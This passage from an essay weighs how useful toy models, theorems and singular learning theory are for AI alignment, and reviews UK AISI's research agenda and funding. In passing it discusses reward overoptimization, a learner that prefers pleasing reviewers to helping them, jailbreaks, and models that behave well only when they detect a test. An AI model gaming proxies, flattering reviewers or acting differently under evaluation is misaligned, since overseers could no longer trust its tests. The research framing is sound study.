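| Preference training and best-of-N | Choices follow the Bradley–Terry model; the reward model's average error is small | Yes, with labeled answers | Average true reward: yes, where someone can mark the answers | Exam questions; "gold" reward models | An adopted method (DPO) and confirmed predictions |
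| KL penalties | Reward errors are heavy-tailed, or the base model is an ideal Bayesian imitator | Tails: partly. Bayesian ideal: no | Divergence needed for a high proxy reward: yes | Tails of two reward models; the silent teacher | A warning, and a quantity to monitor |
| PAC guarantees and hallucination | Later examples resemble training; facts follow no rule | Partly | Rate of false statements: yes | Small models trained on film facts and invented biographies | An explanation of some errors |
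| Asking a mentor | Advice carries over between similar situations | No, without a reliable measure of similarity | Total regret against the mentor: no | CoinRun agents that ask for help, but not the algorithm itself | An impossibility result |
| Safe exploration | A safe start, visible costs and resets | Often for robots, seldom for language model agents | Unsafe steps: yes, where costs are visible | Spinal stimulation data, drones, Safety Gym | A method that Safe RLHF uses |
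| Infra-Bayesianism | Some hypothesis is both true and informative | Observations can count against a hypothesis but can't establish it | Regret against the best guaranteed reward: only in small invented problems | Two-armed bandits, Newcomb's problem | A research agenda |

Developers have generally learned most from a toy model when they could measure the quantity in its theorem. Anyone can count sampled answers and mark them right or wrong, so Huang and colleagues could test whether best-of-N sampling deteriorates. Regret against a mentor is much harder to measure. Suppose the mentor's choice in some situation carries a 0.1% risk of disaster and the agent's carries 0.2%. By the usual statistical standards, an experimenter would need about 23,000 trials of each choice to tell them apart, and the result would apply only to that situation.

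Developers also tend to adopt a procedure without its guarantee. DPO's users minimize its loss even though the penalty doesn't stop the odds from growing when data are scarce. Safe RLHF kept the Lagrange multiplier but relaxed its limit on every answer to a limit on the average across answers. Benchmark makers subtract points for wrong answers, and the case for doing so doesn't depend on the theorem about pretraining. A likely reason is that a guarantee is of little use once an assumption fails, but developers can still judge the procedure by its results.

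Two cases don't fit the pattern. Quantilization is easy to run on a language model and its cap is exact, yet published tests on language models are hard to find. Best-of-N sampling has a matching cap and is simpler, which may explain the lack of tests. The argument about Bayesian imitators is the opposite exception. Nobody can check its central assumption, but it led Cohen and colleagues to the silent-teacher experiment and to practical advice about watching the total divergence over a conversation. Constrained policy optimization had a strong theorem but was worse than simpler methods at staying within the limit. It fits the pattern better than this suggests, because researchers could find the problem by counting violations. Seven cases are too few to establish a rule.

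### How something could happen and how it does

Toy models in other sciences raise a similar problem. Reutlinger, Hangleiter and Hartmann (2016), in *Understanding (With) Toy Models*, ask how a model known to be false can help anyone understand the world. Their answer depends largely on whether the model belongs to a well-confirmed theory, in which case they call it an embedded toy model. For example, a model of only the Earth and the Sun leaves out the Moon and the other planets, but astronomers can use Newtonian mechanics to add them and calculate how much the orbit changes.

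Reutlinger and colleagues call Thomas Schelling's model of segregation autonomous because it isn't based on a general theory. People of two colors start at random places on a grid, and each person moves if fewer than about 30% of their neighbors are the same color as them. Segregated areas soon form, even if everyone would prefer a mixed city. Real residents also differ in income and can't always move, and no general theory exists for calculating how those factors would change the result. Reutlinger and colleagues conclude that Schelling showed how segregation could arise without strong prejudice, but not that Chicago's segregation did arise that way.

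Other philosophers reply that real cities are susceptible to segregation through mild preferences, as the model describes. That may be right, but a city with this susceptibility can still have become segregated through discrimination. Similarly, a reward model may have the rare errors that Huang and colleagues describe, even if a particular drop in quality came from a programming mistake. To explain that drop, someone would have to examine the answers the reward model selected.

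Most toy models of alignment resemble Schelling's, since researchers have no confirmed theory of deep learning that would let them calculate the effect of what they left out. A few results don't need such a theory. The N-fold cap on best-of-N requires only that the N answers be independent draws from the same model, which developers can ensure in their software. The cap therefore holds exactly for a language model of any size, though it doesn't predict whether quality will fall.

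An autonomous model can also be a step toward a better one. Reutlinger and colleagues describe an economic model in which people who meet put all their money into a random exchange. A later version, which lets them save a fraction, matches real income data more closely. Plaut and colleagues made similar progress by following their impossibility result for complicated mentors with a guarantee for simpler ones. But the economists could check their revised model against income data, and there is no equivalent data yet for checking the mentor theorems.

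### Why impossibility theorems warn without predicting

Schelling's model is most effective against the claim that segregation requires strong prejudice, because a single possible case refutes it. Impossibility theorems can refute general claims about AI in the same way. Kwa and colleagues refuted the claim that a small KL divergence always prevents extreme overoptimization, and Fluri and colleagues refuted the claim that a low average error guarantees low regret. A developer whose safety argument relies on either claim has to change the argument, even if the counterexample is artificial.

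The developer may also want to know how likely the failure is, which these theorems usually don't show. Many of them have the form "for every learner, there is an environment in which it fails". Suppose there are 10,000 possible buildings, and every navigation rule makes a robot fall down the stairs in exactly one of them. Every rule then fails somewhere, but a robot in a randomly chosen building has only a 0.01% chance of falling. The same statement would be true if every rule failed in half the buildings, but the chance of falling would then be 50%.

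Kalai and colleagues' theorem about hallucination has a more useful form because researchers can compare it with a model's actual errors. Under its assumptions, every well-calibrated model must produce at least a certain share of false statements, and researchers can calculate that minimum from the singleton rate and the miscalibration. This made experiments like Miao and Kearns's possible.

To turn a toy model's warning into a prediction, researchers have to measure the condition the failure depends on. Kwa and colleagues did this by checking two open reward models for heavy tails, and they didn't find the kind that would lead to the failure. Their theorem still holds, but developers who use those two models have less reason to worry about it.

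### Toy models made of real networks

Some researchers study simplified systems without proving theorems about them. Liu uses "toy model" in *When I say "toy models", what do I mean?* (2026) for any study in which either the network or the data is simpler than in mainstream AI. Theorems usually require both to be simple, but a researcher who doesn't need a theorem can train a full-sized language model on an artificial task or fit a simple network to complicated data. Gao and colleagues' study of overoptimization was partly a toy model in this sense, because it used real language models but replaced human judges with a reward model.

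Liu acknowledges the common objection that what works in a toy model may fail in a real one, or may work there for entirely different reasons. Liu proposes interpolation, which means moving from the toy to the real system by changing one feature at a time. One student was studying an odd effect in an image generator trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes. The effect also appeared in a small network trained on points in a plane, but the measurement developed on the small network didn't carry over. Liu advised keeping the large network and reducing the data to ten images, one from each class. If the effect changes at one of these steps, researchers know which simplification to examine.

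Of the seven lines of work, the one on hallucination comes closest to having such a path. Miao and Kearns went from word-pair models to small transformers and found that repeating examples late in training helped in one design and hurt in another. The mentor algorithms would need a longer series of experiments, because moving from a single risk score to a neural network's representation of a hospital patient changes nearly everything at once.

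### Singular learning theory

Researchers in singular learning theory try to combine theorems with measurements on trained networks. The theory, which Sumio Watanabe has developed over more than two decades, describes Bayesian learning in models such as neural networks, where many different weight settings can produce the same behavior. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) argue in *You Are What You Eat* that alignment needs a theory of this kind, because two networks can do equally well in training and then behave differently in use. They say testing alone can't give enough assurance about widely deployed general systems.

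The central formula gives each region of possible weights a "free energy". After n training examples, it is approximately

n·L + λ·log n

where L is the average loss of the best weights in the region. The local learning coefficient λ measures how complex that solution is. Hoogland (2025), in *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, explains that the volume of weights whose loss is within ε of the best shrinks roughly as ε^λ. With λ = 2, for example, a tolerance ten times stricter leaves about a hundredth of the volume. A Bayesian learner gives most of its belief to the region with the lowest free energy.

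Suppose a network could learn either to please its reviewers, with a loss of 0.51 and λ = 10, or to help them, with a loss of 0.50 and λ = 50 (these numbers are invented).

| Examples | Free energy of pleasing | Free energy of helping | Bayesian learner prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5,192 | 5,461 | Pleasing |
| 100,000 | 51,115 | 50,576 | Helping |

The learner prefers the unwanted behavior until it has seen about 43,000 examples, and only then switches to the intended one, even though the intended one fits the data better from the start. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues suggest that this could be a fundamental reason that AI systems are difficult to align.

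Most of the theory's results assume Bayesian learning, but developers train networks by gradient descent, which may not find the weights a Bayesian would consider most probable. Hoogland's answer is to derive predictions for the ideal Bayesian learner and then test them on networks trained the usual way. In 2023, one researcher used the formula to predict that training would include stages in which the loss stays about the same while λ falls. The researcher and colleagues then found one such stage in small language models and two in transformers they had trained on regression problems.

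This is good evidence by the standards applied to the seven lines of work, because the prediction concerned a quantity that researchers can estimate in a trained network. The same researcher argued in an online debate that a tested fundamental theory supports far more conclusions than an experiment with no theory behind it, and that machine learning has many one-off findings that led nowhere. This is plausible, because a formula that has passed several independent tests can be trusted to some extent in an untried setting. An isolated finding about one network gives little indication of which other networks share it.

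A skeptic in the debate agreed that the theory had made correct and nontrivial predictions, but didn't think this showed it was useful. The skeptic argued that almost any test for large changes in a network might detect the stages in small language models, and that experiments alone could have answered the questions the theory had been used to study. The advocate replied that the loss curve would have missed some of the changes, and that without the theory nobody would have known which of thousands of possible measurements to watch. The skeptic said that better predictions of models' later behavior would be much more persuasive. That demand is reasonable, and finding stages in training doesn't meet it.

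Hoogland also defends theory with a historical example. After a steam boiler explosion near Norwich killed ten people in 1817, a parliamentary committee recommended wrought iron, safety valves and pressure tests. Thermodynamics later gave engineers a deeper understanding of engines. Hoogland compares the committee's recommendations to today's guardrails and tests of dangerous capabilities, and expects that AI will also need a deeper theory. But the skeptic could use the same example, since engineers had safety valves before they had thermodynamics.

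### Demski and Shah on whether learning theory is relevant

Abram Demski and Rohin Shah had a similar disagreement in 2021, in the comments on Demski's forum post *Re-Define Intent Alignment?*. Shah had said in a talk that he didn't expect formal learning theory to be relevant to alignment. Demski agreed about classical learning theory, but thought newer tools such as infra-Bayesianism went beyond its limits.

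Shah's main complaint was about theories of why neural networks generalize. A network that learns to read real handwritten digits can also memorize randomly labeled ones, but then it can't generalize. Its success on the real digits must therefore depend on something about the world, and Shah thought theorists were reluctant to make assumptions about the world.

Demski answered that infra-Bayesianism does make such an assumption, namely that people can usefully describe part of the world without describing all of it. If some partial description is true and would let an agent guarantee a certain reward, the agent eventually earns at least that much. The assumption would fail in a world where nobody could predict anything without modeling every particle. Shah found this convincing and considered the assumption reasonable. He thought infra-Bayesianism could plausibly help eventually, but said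 current work didn't seem to be making much progress.

By the end, they mostly differed about what they wanted from a theory. Demski wanted results that could serve as premises in a safety argument, and didn't require them to explain deep learning's success or lead to systems that could compete with neural networks. Demski's *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*, written earlier in 2021, described formal work as filling a gap in a field that also needed experiments and informal arguments.

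Later work gives each of them some support. Theorists have proved regret bounds of the kind Demski hoped for, and in 2026 Aryal and colleagues built a working agent. But that agent handles only small problems without lasting states, so the theorems still can't serve as premises in an argument about a language model.

### What UK AISI lists and what funders have paid for

UK AISI has a separate agenda for learning theory. For each topic, the agenda distinguishes "established" problems from new questions on which the institute knows of no prior work. Several of these new questions concern toy models.

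| Question | Status in the agenda |
|---|---|
| What are the simplest toy settings in which a failure on unfamiliar inputs is the likeliest result of training? | Established |
| Does a measure of difficulty from Kosoy's ambiguous online learning predict which networks resist jailbreaks (prompts that get around safeguards)? | Established |
| When can a learner work out a reward that depends on facts it never observes? | Established |
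| Can average regret go to zero when there are traps and the true environment is outside the learner's hypotheses? | No known prior work |
| Can theorists split training updates into those that improve true quality and those that only raise the proxy, and limit the long-run damage? | No known prior work |
| Can theorists limit how severe a system's mistakes could be, given how much power an attacker has? | No known prior work |

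The question about traps combines two problems that theorists have mostly solved separately, using Kosoy's advisor for the first and infra-Bayesian hypotheses for the second. UK AISI suggests password-guessing games as a test. If a vault locks permanently after one wrong six-digit code, a learner with no other information has a one-in-a-million chance of opening it. A useful theorem would have to give the learner some help or compare it with a policy that doesn't know the code either.

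Another question on the agenda is whether the local learning coefficient can predict when a model will gain an ability or change in honesty. An experiment showing that it can would do much to satisfy skeptics of singular learning theory.

UK AISI's list of research areas is good evidence of interest from one institution, though not from the whole field, because AISI said when introducing the list that it had deliberately chosen areas the AI safety community "currently underrates".

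According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the Alignment Project chose 60 projects from more than 800 applications in its first round, in fields that include learning theory. Total funding reached £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. LawZero received a grant for Scientist AI, and Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford received one to study a training method whose results should follow a known probability distribution. If the method works at scale, it could narrow the gap between what theorists can analyze and what developers train.

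Brooks (2026) reports in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* that four Canadian projects in the same program draw on fields such as game theory, statistics and physics, and that each receives up to $165,000 a year. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists a project by Kosoy called "Learning-Theoretic AI Safety", now closed. According to Innovate UK's *Safeguarded AI*, a call for theory under the ARIA program offered up to £3.5 million for 10 to 16 awards in the first year.

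It isn't clear how long this support will last. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* says applications are closed and a similar program is unlikely in 2026, though the institute expects to offer other academic grants. The grants are also too recent to show whether theorists will produce something developers use.

### When AI can do the proofs and the experiments

AI systems now prove hard theorems, including some in this field. GPT-6 Astra, for example, improved Kosoy and Pathak's regret bound. AI systems may also take over much of the experimental work in alignment research by testing possible fixes on many models. We can only infer how this would affect toy models, and it could make them more or less useful.

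As provers get faster, choosing assumptions may become the bottleneck. A theorem establishes that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, and a faster prover doesn't make those assumptions true. Missing proofs were seldom the main obstacle in the seven lines of work. Quantilizers need a base policy with known risk, the mentor algorithms need a reliable measure of similarity, and PAC guarantees need deployment to resemble training. More theorems about each wouldn't necessarily show a developer which ones apply to a particular model.

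AI could help with the assumptions too. An AI prover could search for the weakest assumption that still gives a useful guarantee, and automated experiments could test whether it holds in many networks. Researchers could then discard a bad toy model in days instead of defending it for years. People might still have to decide what counts as harm, but that is a small part of theorists' current work.

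Theory may instead matter less. If automated researchers can try thousands of fixes and keep the ones that work, developers may not need to know why those fixes work. Several successes in the seven lines of work already look like this, with developers adopting procedures because they performed well.

This argument is strongest for failures that researchers can measure and repeat, such as false answers to factual questions. Even there, trying many fixes and keeping the one with the best test score is a form of best-of-N sampling. If one candidate fix in 1,000 scores well without fixing the failure, a search through 1,000 candidates has a 63% chance of including at least one such fix, which may get the top score. The theory of overoptimization therefore applies to automated safety research as well as to chatbots, and it supports the old precaution of checking the winning fix with a test not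 used in the search.

Experiments are much less useful when nobody can safely repeat a disaster, or when a model behaves well whenever it detects a test. A theorem could be more valuable in these cases, but developers would still need evidence that its assumptions held, and the same obstacles would make much of that evidence hard to get.
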